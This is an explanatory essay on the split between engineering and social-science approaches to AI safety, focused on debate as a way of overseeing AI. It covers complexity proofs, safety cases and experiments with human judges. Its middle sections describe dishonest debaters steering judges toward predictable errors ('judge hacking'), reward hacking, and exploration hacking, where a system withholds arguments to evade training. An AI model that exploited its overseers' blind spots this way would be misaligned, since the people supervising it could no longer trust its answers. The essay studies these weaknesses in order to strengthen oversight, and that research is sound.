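# Why Engineers and Social Scientists Disagree about AI Safety Strategy

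## What the two approaches are and where they part

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Researchers often disagree about strategy, partly because of their different professional backgrounds. Computer scientists and mathematicians mostly look for failures in the AI system and the procedure that trains it, while psychologists, sociologists and accident investigators mostly look for them in the people and organisations around the system. Many researchers do both, and some engineers have argued strongly for studying people.

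Debate, a strategy for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, shows how the two approaches differ. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to the same question, taking turns to argue. A human judge reads the transcript and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) give the example of choosing a holiday, where one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Alaska's advocate points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bali's advocate replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, Alaska's advocate has no answer, and Bali wins. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passport offices beforehand. If both debaters are good, the loser's silence is some evidence that no better objection exists, so the judge can read one short exchange instead of a large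 tree of arguments.

An engineer looking at this plan asks whether the true answer wins when both sides argue as well as possible, or whether a clever liar can always find a reply. Irving and Askell stated their hope as a hypothesis that optimal play, meaning the argument most convincing to a human, results in true and useful answers. A psychologist asks whether this judge will read every line, whether she will favour the debater who sounds sure or the one defending the place she already wanted to visit, and whether she will be as careful with the two-hundredth transcript as with the first. These questions bear directly on the engineer's hypothesis, because it depends on what humans find convincing.

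### The terms of the dispute

The engineering approach is to make AI safe mainly by designing, training and testing AI systems and the procedures for overseeing them, and by proving properties of both. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, works this way. It sketches a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It then looks for gaps in the sketch and tries to turn each into a well-defined problem for an existing field such as theoretical computer science.

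The social-science approach to AI safety is to study how people, organisations and institutions behave around AI, and to design for that behaviour. It includes much of human factors, a partly engineering field that studies how people perform with machines and how to design machines and work to suit them. Other researchers study the wider sociotechnical system, which is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives around it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) states their central claim, that real-world safety is always a product of technical design together with bureaucracy, labour, social convention and power.

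Both approaches are concerned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping a language model's behaviour. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe three steps. Researchers collect people's preferences among a model's outputs, use those preferences to train a reward model that predicts how much people would approve of any new output, and then train the original model to score well with the reward model. The obvious weakness is that raters sometimes approve of wrong answers. For instance, a rater may be unable to tell from reading computer code whether it will run. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda uses that example to introduce scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding an AI correctly when people cannot efficiently judge its behaviour. The term also covers methods meant to solve the problem, such as debate.

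Experimenters usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single adviser, who may have been told to defend the wrong answer, tries to persuade the judge. If judges do better with two debaters than with one consultant, having an opponent probably helped.

Many oversight schemes also give the human checker an AI assistant, which exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. UK AISI adds that overconfident raters may make the opposite error and ignore help they should have taken. For ways to avoid both errors, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, AI safety researchers writing about how to combine human and machine judgement, refer readers to psychology, cognitive science, education and human-computer interaction.

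### The 2019 proposal

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, and they turned to social science because an engineering plan relied on people answering questions reliably. The plan was to ask people many questions about what they want, train a model on the answers, and optimise AI systems against that model. If people answered reliably, only the machine learning would remain uncertain. But people have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and some questions are too big for anyone to think through.

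Debate might repair some of this, because a judge can follow an argument that she could never have come up with. But it might also make things worse, because a judge who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed will reward debaters that confirm them, and training will then produce debaters that are very good at it. Researchers now use the terms "judge exploitation" and "judge hacking" for winning through the judge's predictable mistakes. Irving and Askell guessed that debate would correct errors if judges were above some threshold of ability and amplify them if judges were below it. They admitted that the threshold was only an intuition, and that nobody knew which side of it people were on.

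So the safety of the scheme depended on an unknown fact about people, which they proposed to measure. Language models in 2019 could not sustain a debate worth judging, so people would play the debaters as well as the judge. Each experiment would test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. Identifying the winning strategy is much harder than it looks. If debaters were picked at random, honesty might win easily simply because none of them had practised lying.

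Irving and Askell had tried a few small versions of debate. In one game, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about it. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw on the picture and, at the end, one pixel that each reveals. In informal play the honest debater usually won, by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller patches until a single pixel could expose the lie. Irving and Askell did not trust this result, because a judge could spoil the game by asking each player to spend fifteen seconds naming details. A human liar struggles to invent details that quickly, but an AI might not, so the honest debater may have won because people are slow to make up lies. They were worried about internal validity, which is whether an experiment's result comes from the cause that the experimenters have in mind.

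They also held debates between experts in front of lay judges. In an early one, on a question in theoretical computer science, the judge misread the question, the honest debater didn't notice, and the judge picked the liar as a result. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problem, they let judges interrupt with questions, and every judge picked the honest side. A handful of debates among colleagues is weak evidence, and Irving and Askell warned readers against treating the transcripts as data. They concluded only that the format of a debate matters a great deal.

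Even a well-run experiment would leave a problem of external validity, which is whether its results hold in other settings. Findings about human debaters had to carry over to AI debaters that did not yet exist, which the paper concedes is "a hard ask". One reader in the forum thread *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* argued that advanced AIs will have a different mix of abilities from people, so the debate format that works best for humans may not work best for machines. Language models can now argue for themselves, which removes part of this difficulty but does not help with the other half of the proposal, which concerns whether human judges are good enough.

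The paper's title suggests a broader role for social scientists than the paper gives them. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), said that the company would hire some full time and listed the relevant fields: experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, with neuroscience and law as related fields. The list omits anthropology and sociology. The company wanted people who could design careful experiments on human judgement.

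Irving and Askell wrote that most social science tries to understand people going about their ordinary lives, whereas their own goal was "engineering rather than science". Engineers can train judges who need it and drop those who still do badly, an advantage that a psychologist studying juries doesn't have. But results from selected and trained judges are weak evidence about the people a company ends up hiring as judges.

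A self-described social scientist in the same forum thread agreed with the title but doubted the contents. They thought the programme looked more like cognitive science, because its experiments would leave out the particular places and cultures in which people form ethical judgements. Another commenter found something patronising in the invitation, as if outsiders were being told how they were *allowed* to help.

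### Objections to the method and to the agenda

Sloane and Moss (2019) made the methodological complaint a few months later in *AI's social sciences deficit*, a comment piece that cites Irving and Askell. Technologists had started turning to social scientists for help with ethics, safety and alignment, but Sloane and Moss thought these technologists were drawing only on quantitative social science. "AI does not fail people in a lab," they wrote; "it fails them in real life". They argued for using the full range of social science, including qualitative work such as long interviews and months of observation.

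This criticism is a little unfair to the debate proposal, because the systems that worried Irving and Askell did not exist in 2019 and nobody could have watched them fail in use. It has more force against human feedback as companies actually collect it. An experimenter decides in advance what to measure, while an observer on site may notice a failure that nobody had thought to measure. The concern is construct validity, or whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. A rater's click goes into the training data as a "preference", but it may reflect haste or a liking for long answers. Cognitive scientists working in the experimental tradition have since raised the same concern. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback signals measure. They point to decades of research on how irrelevant alternatives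 shift people's choices and how an arbitrary starting number skews their estimates, and they note that AI developers have rarely applied this research.

Other critics had little interest in improving the experiments because they objected to the agenda the experiments served, and no result about debate judges would answer that objection. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, observed that large AI companies were putting money into AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). The British government had just given £100 million to a new taskforce. Lazar and Nelson judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and held that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced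 AI. According to Data & Society's summary of the article, they thought accountability for the companies and a say for a wider range of people were missing.

Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger made a similar argument that autumn in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They criticized the same taskforce, which had announced that it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". They agreed that the government needed such experts, but used past design failures to argue against relying on them alone. Car designers built seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at higher rates. The makers of pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that estimate oxygen in the blood, failed to ensure that the devices were accurate on darker skin, and during the COVID pandemic they routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels.

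These are good examples of capable engineers testing against the wrong standard. They are weaker evidence about the remedy, because engineers can also make a dummy with a female body or recalibrate an oximeter once somebody notices the need. The essay also raises a question that does not depend on this history. The government wanted AI to stay aligned with "our values and intentions", and Vallor and Luger asked which of its technical experts had any training in deciding whose those were.

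That complaint persists. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of them never define "values" and that some use criteria set without any human input.

The disagreement does not divide neatly between social scientists and engineers. In November 2023 Lazar helped to run a workshop at Stanford that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. According to Valenzuela and Harding, one argument there for including more people came from a theorem by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang. It concerns an agent who cares about several things but can optimise only a proxy that omits some of them. Under mild assumptions, optimising the proxy for long enough leaves the agent arbitrarily badly off, because the process keeps taking value from what the proxy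 omits to raise what it counts. Hadfield-Menell then interpreted the omitted things as omitted people, so that a group whose interests the designers leave out ends up worse off than before. Members of the audience doubted that the theorem's assumptions hold in real systems, especially the assumption that the various goods are independent of each other.

Some technical researchers have also publicly endorsed the sociotechnical case. Victoria Krakovna, David Krueger and Julian Michael, all known for technical work, co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025). In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper told readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment researchers, that safety is not a property of a model and that confusing safety with alignment is a pervasive mistake.

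### The human problem in 2026

The taskforce that drew so much criticism in 2023 later became UK AISI, and Irving went to work there. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, has a title that goes further than that of his 2019 paper. Its five authors are AI safety researchers, psychologists and a neuroscientist. They argue that alignment is "largely" a human problem because human judgement enters at every stage, as people curate the data, express the preferences, audit the finished systems and oversee them at work. Yet researchers have barely examined how people make these judgements. The paper names five bottlenecks in human supervision.

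One bottleneck is that human judgement is biased and depends on context. OpenAI's 2019 announcement gave the example that people's ratings of how wrong an action is can change depending on whether the question includes the word "morally". Another is that values are plural and contested, so two careful raters may disagree without either making a mistake. Attention and throughput are also limited. UK AISI's agenda describes an auditor who watches a stream of AI actions, nearly all of them fine, and has to stay alert for the rare one that is not. People are also poor at counterfactual reasoning, which here presumably means working out what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. The last bottleneck is expertise, since a supervisor can verify only what she can understand.

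The inclusion of contested values on the list is a real change from 2019, when Irving and Askell wrote mainly about aligning AI with one individual because they considered that hard enough already. The list still omits other things the critics wanted, above all company incentives and political power. Voudouris and colleagues observe that AI systems lack the norms and institutions that make it reasonably safe to delegate work to people, but their programme concentrates on strengthening the signal that supervisors provide. Lazar and Nelson would probably still consider this a technical agenda, though one that uses better psychology.

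Engineers could also question the word "largely", because some developers already use less human judgement than the paper's description suggests. In Constitutional AI, a relative of RLHF that Valenzuela and Harding also describe, people write a list of principles and a language model ranks outputs against it, instead of people ranking the outputs themselves. This reduces the human contribution, though each human choice arguably then has more influence.

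### Three disputes

A good deal of the quarrel between the approaches comes from people answering different questions about the same strategy.

One dispute is about whether the strategy could work at all, given a judge of some stated ability. Mathematical proofs about debate address this question, and the people who argue about it are mostly on the technical side, though not all of them are optimists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about delegating alignment research to AI systems, warns that human approval does not indicate correctness, and that debate in its existing form may fail because it lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten arguments that share a false premise give about as much support as one. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results from complexity theory. Deciding whether a system satisfies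 a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is computationally intractable in the worst case for simple neural networks, and no procedure can do it for fully general programs. He notes that these results limit the prospects for a universal test but leave open whether a given system passes a particular test.

A separate dispute is over whether the strategy works in practice. Even if debate is feasible with attentive judges, a company with a launch date may pay its judges per verdict or overrule them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a standard accuracy score for classifiers, draws on earlier technological disasters and concludes that safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, organisations and incentives. It recommends measures that studying the debate game would not suggest, including senior posts for safety staff and rewards for habitual critics. Großmann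 adds that systems that are each aligned can still do harm together. These doubts about use are compatible with a proof of feasibility. Conversely, a method with no theory behind it may work tolerably well for current systems.

Engineers and social scientists also disagree about what counts as showing either of these things. Sloane and Moss's objection is part of this dispute, as are most arguments about validity. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, leaves open how far the disciplines behind each field shape its standards of evidence. Those standards are unlikely to divide neatly by discipline, since 77 of the 93 researchers who answered the survey in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) identified with more than one research area.

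Suppose judges in an experiment pick the honest debater four times out of five. A theorist will ask whether a more skilled liar would have won. An experimental psychologist will ask who the judges were and whether the liars gave themselves away, and someone who studies workplaces may ask whether anyone will read the transcripts once the novelty wears off. All three can accept the result and still disagree about whether to rely on debate, and repeating the experiment with more judges would do little to resolve their disagreement.

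## Mathematical proofs about debate and the judge they assume

The engineers' case for debate begins with a mathematical argument that is easiest to see through an example. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the sum of a list of 1,024 single digits. The judge does not have time to add them all, but she can add two numbers and look up any one entry in the list. The true sum is 4,600, and Alice claims that it is 4,606.

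The judge asks Alice for two subtotals, one for each half of the list. They must add up to 4,606 or Alice loses immediately, so at least one must be false. Suppose the true subtotals are 2,310 and 2,290, and Alice answers 2,316 and 2,290. Bob has added up the list himself, and he points to the first half. Alice then has to give subtotals for the two quarters inside it, and again at least one must be false. Each round halves the disputed part of the list, so after ten rounds a single entry is left. By then Alice has made a false claim about that entry, for instance that entry 389 is a 7. The judge checks the entry and sees that it is a 1, so Bob wins.

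Alice could have spread her error differently but not removed it, because two true subtotals can't add up to a false total. If she had told the truth, every subtotal would have been correct whichever half Bob chose, and the last entry would have matched her claim. So the honest player wins, whether that is Alice or Bob, and the judge needs ten small additions and one lookup. A list of a million numbers would take only twenty rounds.

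The argument works only if the honest debater can find the false half in every round and the judge reads the final entry correctly. Theorists have worked mostly on the debater and have mostly assumed that the judge is reliable.

### The 2018 theorem

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) applied the same halving to a much harder task, counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states how many there are in the whole range and in its lower half, Bob says which half she has got wrong, and they repeat this until the judge only has to check whether one number is prime. The example illustrates a general result, that a judge who can do a modest amount of checking can get right answers to questions far beyond her by watching two perfect debaters. These include many questions on which a single adviser probably could not have proved the answer to her.

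The formal version replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, H can solve the problems in the class P. If an adviser can show H a supporting argument x for a question q, H can confirm a "yes" whenever some x passes its check, written ∃x H(q, x). That gives the class NP, which includes problems like very large sudoku puzzles, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check.

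When an opponent can reply with y, Alice wins only if she has an argument x that survives every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and theorists believe it is much larger. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many turns gives the right answer.

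Irving and colleagues took this as a reason for hope. In theory, the ability of the AI systems and the quality of their training would limit what debate could achieve, rather than the weakness of the supervisor. But they called the complexity results "analogies only", with good reason. The theorem lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, and that judge is a program that makes no errors. A human judge does make errors, and we can't design her to suit the problem. Her verdicts at the end of each possible line of argument define a game, which optimal debaters will play perfectly, including the parts where she is wrong. The paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues wrote that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

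### Debaters who cannot work everything out

The 2018 theorem also gives both debaters unlimited computing power. This hardly matters in the sum game, where Bob only has to add up a list, but it matters a great deal when the debaters are counting primes. For numbers up to 200 binary digits long, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2^100 steps, so no real debater in Bob's position could know which half was false.

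*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, sets a stricter standard: a debate must require little computation from the honest debater as well as from the judge. They treat debate as a game in which one player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the claim and the other's is the probability that she rejects it. In a protocol that meets their standard, the player defending the correct answer has a strategy that runs within a fixed time limit and earns the higher expected payoff, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If training rewards debaters for winning, it favours an honest strategy that a real system could carry out.

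A harder problem arises when an argument breaks down into claims that nobody can simply compute. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a thousand subclaims, one of which is false. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, so he knows there is a flaw somewhere, but finding it would take more computing power than either of them has. The older rules require him to name the false subclaim, and a guess would be right one time in a thousand. Alice may not know where the flaw is either, and she doesn't need to. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Better judges would not solve it, because the flaw almost never reaches the judge.

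*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offered a remedy. Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and has to say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each of the thousand subclaims a 99.9% chance of being true while being certain that one of them is false, because a thousand chances of 0.1% add up to one expected error. Roughly speaking, Alice has to show that a particular probability is wrong, and she has little basis for doing so if she can't locate the flaw either.

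Irving has explained in a forum comment that this protection holds only if Alice knows how to answer the claims correctly and the problem is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. An argument with a thousand indispensable steps is about as unstable as an argument can be, since taking 0.1% off the probability of each step may be enough to overturn the conclusion. A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence is much more stable. The protocol gives no answer to unstable questions, so instability makes it less useful but does not let a dishonest prover win. It is unknown how many important questions are stable. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether something like the error correction used in computing could make unstable arguments stable. It also wants protocols that work with less computing power, because the estimator currently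 needs more than the prover.

Another weakness of the protocol involves the judge more directly. Alice can use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim of a debate will not notice. An older technique called cross-examination guards against this by punishing debaters for inconsistency.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also builds on cross-examination, and studies how much of a debate a human judge has to inspect. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, counting both the question's data and the transcript, that a judge must look at to decide correctly.

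In the sum game, cross-examination would have Alice write down all 1,023 additions at once. Bob points to a wrong one, and the judge reads his pointer, which takes about ten bits, and checks only that addition. More generally, for a computation of m elementary logical steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(m) + 3 bits. Bob's pointer accounts for log₂(m) of them, and the other three are the output Alice claimed for that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge would need to read 23 bits.

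The trick works on the judge's own reasoning too. Alice writes out everything that the judge would have computed in an ordinary debate, and Bob challenges one step of it. This is how Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach their main theorem:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

Here f is a yes-or-no question about n bits of data, DQC is its debate query complexity, and "/poly" means that the judge may receive a limited amount of advice in advance, the same for all inputs of a given length. If an efficient debate can decide a question at all, it can do so with a number of queries that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that is around twenty queries. This number can't be reduced much, because a question whose answer depends on every bit of the input needs at least about log₂(n) queries, and letting the judge choose them at random saves only a few.

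An engineer can reasonably read this as evidence that human oversight could take a manageable amount of work. A human factors researcher might worry that such a judge has no room for error. A juror in an ordinary trial can miss a detail and still reach the right verdict because other evidence supports it. An efficient debate removes that redundancy, so a single misreading can decide the case.

The number of bits a judge reads is also a poor measure of human effort. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long that ends with the judge deciding whether one statement about a "free functor" follows from three others, without knowing what a functor is. This takes very little reading but may be hard work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open how the count changes when the judge's verdicts come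 from human judgement instead of a known computation.

### A judge with predictable mistakes

If the earlier list of 1,024 digits were handwritten, the judge might misread only the 1s with long upstrokes, taking them for 7s. If ten entries, about 1% of the list, were written that way, she would score about 99% on a random sample.

Alice again claims that the total is 4,606, but this time she picks one of the ten entries in advance, say entry 389. In every round she adds her extra 6 to the total for the half that contains it and tells the truth about the other half. Bob is honest and competent, so he points to the false half each time, as Alice intended. After ten rounds they reach entry 389. Alice says that it is a 7, Bob says that it is a 1, and the judge sees a 7.

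Alice can do this in every debate, so a judge who is right about 99% of entries may still get every verdict wrong. Bob can win only by cheating as well, by pointing to a true subtotal that covers another of the misread digits. When Alice is honest, cheating is even easier for Bob, because he chooses the halves and can lead her to a digit that the judge will misread. Finding the error and pointing it out doesn't help the honest debater in any of these cases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the general point that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it.

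Alice can exploit the judge's mistakes because they are predictable, and they survive a second look that would usually correct random ones. No one has to tell her about the handwriting, because she will tend to discover it by trial and error during training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the same argument about AI systems that do research, which is that optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

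Irving proposed a partial defence in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob marks at most that fraction of the possible questions, and if the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. Alice can then win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

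With ε at 1%, Bob could rewrite ten of the 1,024 digits, and Alice could no longer prove an exact total, even a true one. But changing ten digits shifts the sum by at most 90, so she could still prove that it is above 4,500. In this example, the protection makes what Alice can prove less precise, which seems acceptable if a rough answer will do.

The difficulty is deciding what ε is a fraction of. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer them towards strange questions that fall almost entirely within the other 1%. Irving says that accuracy on ordinary questions is not enough for safety. In the comments, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about alignment, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer to check against. One suggestion was to have teams of experts spend much longer on some questions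 and compare their answers with the judge's. Another, which its proposer conceded "isn't amazing", was to raise ε until it starts to obstruct useful work and then lower it slightly. That would base the safety margin on how much obstruction the developer can tolerate.

### Whether more judges would help

When Irving and colleagues listed remedies for biased judges in 2018, they began with a majority vote. Suppose that each of eleven judges is wrong 30% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when six or more of them err together, and the probability of that is

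Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(11−k) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8%. If all eleven share the same misconception, they are wrong together, and the majority errs 30% of the time, just like a single judge. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, points out that the standard theory of juries, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785, takes independence for granted.

Most panels are somewhere in between. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of a panel's error as ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K, where K is the number of judges, ε is the probability that each judge is wrong, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, eleven judges do slightly worse on this measure than two independent ones, and a thousand do hardly any better than eleven. Correlation may be especially high among AI judges, which often share training data.

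Even the 8% figure understates the risk if a debater can steer. If the judges' errors are fixed blind spots, scattered independently over the list of 1,024 digits, a majority of the judges will misread about eighty entries, and Alice needs only one. If each judge misreads only 1% of the list, the chance that even one entry fools six of the eleven is less than one in a million. A jury can therefore be a strong defence against steering when its members are individually good and make their errors in different places, but it is weak if either condition fails.

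Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examined judge errors in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), they show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also predict that majority voting will preserve any error shared by most of the jury, whatever its size. They propose a worst-case standard that covers every claim a dishonest debater could steer towards. They leave open how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should deliberate, how far to trust jurors' stated confidence, and whether to mix people with AI models.

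Carro and colleagues have tested several such juries. They describe their results as evidence about average cases, because their debaters argued for assigned statements and had no chance to look for the judges' weaknesses.

### The assumption about people in the safety case

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to assemble these results into an argument that a particular AI system would be safe to use. The system does AI research for the company that built it, inside a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps twelve hours, retrieve something like a research paper and then reset everything.

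The argument makes four main claims. The first is that debate training has brought the system close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could gain much by changing strategy. The second is that at such an equilibrium the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. The third is that continued training keeps the error rate there once the system is in use. The fourth is that, in the setting where the system is used, so few errors could not add up to a disaster.

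The claim about wrong answers relies on human judgement. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive procedure, M, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and ask a judge to rule on the end of every branch. M is far too long to run, and debate is meant as a shortcut to its answer. A proof about the protocol can support the claim that debate reaches nearly the same answer as M, but it cannot show that M's answer is true, because that answer is built from the judges' verdicts. In the example of the handwritten list, M amounts to the judge reading all 1,024 digits herself. She would mistake ten 1s for 7s and get 4,660, and perfectly trained debaters would learn to defend that number.

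UK AISI's version of the sketch calls the missing premise "good human input". This means that systematic error must be limited both in people's verdicts and in the AI model that imitates those people, since simulated judges would decide the debates. Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors because they expect random ones to cancel out in training. They suggest trial debates as evidence that the error is limited. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, but good performance there may not carry over to fields without known answers, where researchers could only look for biases they already know about. It is also unclear how low the error has to be.

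The sketch deals with some of this by narrowing its scope. It excludes questions that involve value judgements, partly because people are probably less biased about technical ones. It also treats every remaining error as if a competent schemer had chosen it to do the most harm, since nobody can tell where the judges' verdicts are wrong. This is right for errors that a debater can steer towards, but it limits the argument to settings where a few bad actions cannot do much damage. Buhl and colleagues expect human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, and they don't think current techniques can make the overall argument strong.

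### What a proof can settle

The proofs are most decisive when they rule something out. If a dishonest debater can beat an honest one before a flawless judge, as obfuscated arguments allowed under the older rules, there is no point in recruiting better judges until the rules change. A positive result covers any judge and any pair of debaters that meet its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet, which no experiment can cover. It does not show that real judges and debaters meet those assumptions.

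It is an open question whether training will lead the debaters to the equilibrium. A system might avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and UK AISI does not yet know how to rule it out reliably.

A proof also doesn't explain why debate works when it does. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes an experiment in which a debater had to convince an AI judge about an image. With a judge that did not learn, consultancy became less accurate as the advisers became more capable, while debate held steady. But debate barely beat a simple average of the same judge's guesses from random parts of the image. The opponent seemed to help mostly by restraining reward hacking (scoring well on the training signal without doing what it was meant to measure), and the halving argument apparently had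 little to do with it.

A debate that produces the truth may still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses debaters who stay honest and follow the rules but use the transcript to disclose information they should have withheld.

The theory at least narrows down what psychologists would need to measure about judges. Irving wants assumptions about people that are plausible in advance, testable by experiment, and usable in a proof. The relevant figure is a judge's error rate on the questions skilled debaters would lead her to, rather than her average score on ordinary questions, which is easy to obtain. Researchers can identify the questions debaters would lead her to by watching trained debaters, but they have to train the debaters first.

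## Debate experiments with human judges

Most experiments with human judges compare how often people pick the right answer after a debate with how often they pick it without one, or after hearing from a single consultant. This is a simpler measure than the error rate the theory calls for. The debaters have usually had little or no training against human judges, so the results mostly describe debate when nobody is deliberately exploiting the judge.

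### The reading experiments of 2022 to 2024

The early experiments used short stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story and two possible answers to a question about it. Workers did better when they also saw short extracts supporting each answer. Adding a written argument for each answer did not help further, and a quarter of the workers who took a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

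One possible reason was that neither argument addressed the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose sixteen judges who had done well in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts alone, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The drop was small enough to be chance, but the results showed no sign of a gain.

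Results improved when experimenters hid the story from the judge altogether. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired debaters from New York University's debate team, who could read the story and show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without any arguments.

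The results probably changed mostly because the later experiments hid the story from the judges. Parrish's judges could look for the answer in the story themselves, so reading the arguments left them less time to search. In the later experiments, judges got all their information from the debaters, and software verified the quotations, so a lying debater could quote selectively but could not invent a passage. Many real disputes have no verified text to quote from.

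Engineers have paid as much attention to the trend in these studies as to the scores. Michael and colleagues found evidence that more skilled debaters made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges when they optimised the debaters to win. If this pattern holds in general, debate will become more useful as AI systems improve, while relying on a single adviser will become more dangerous. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael cautioned that his own experiment covered only one kind of task, and that the AI judge in Khan's study believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look especially bad.

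### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate still works when judges are likely to have prior opinions, as they do about vaccines and masks but rarely about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, for example that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical ones at blocking airborne viruses. Each judge gave a verdict, spent three rounds questioning either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then gave a second verdict.

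Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%.

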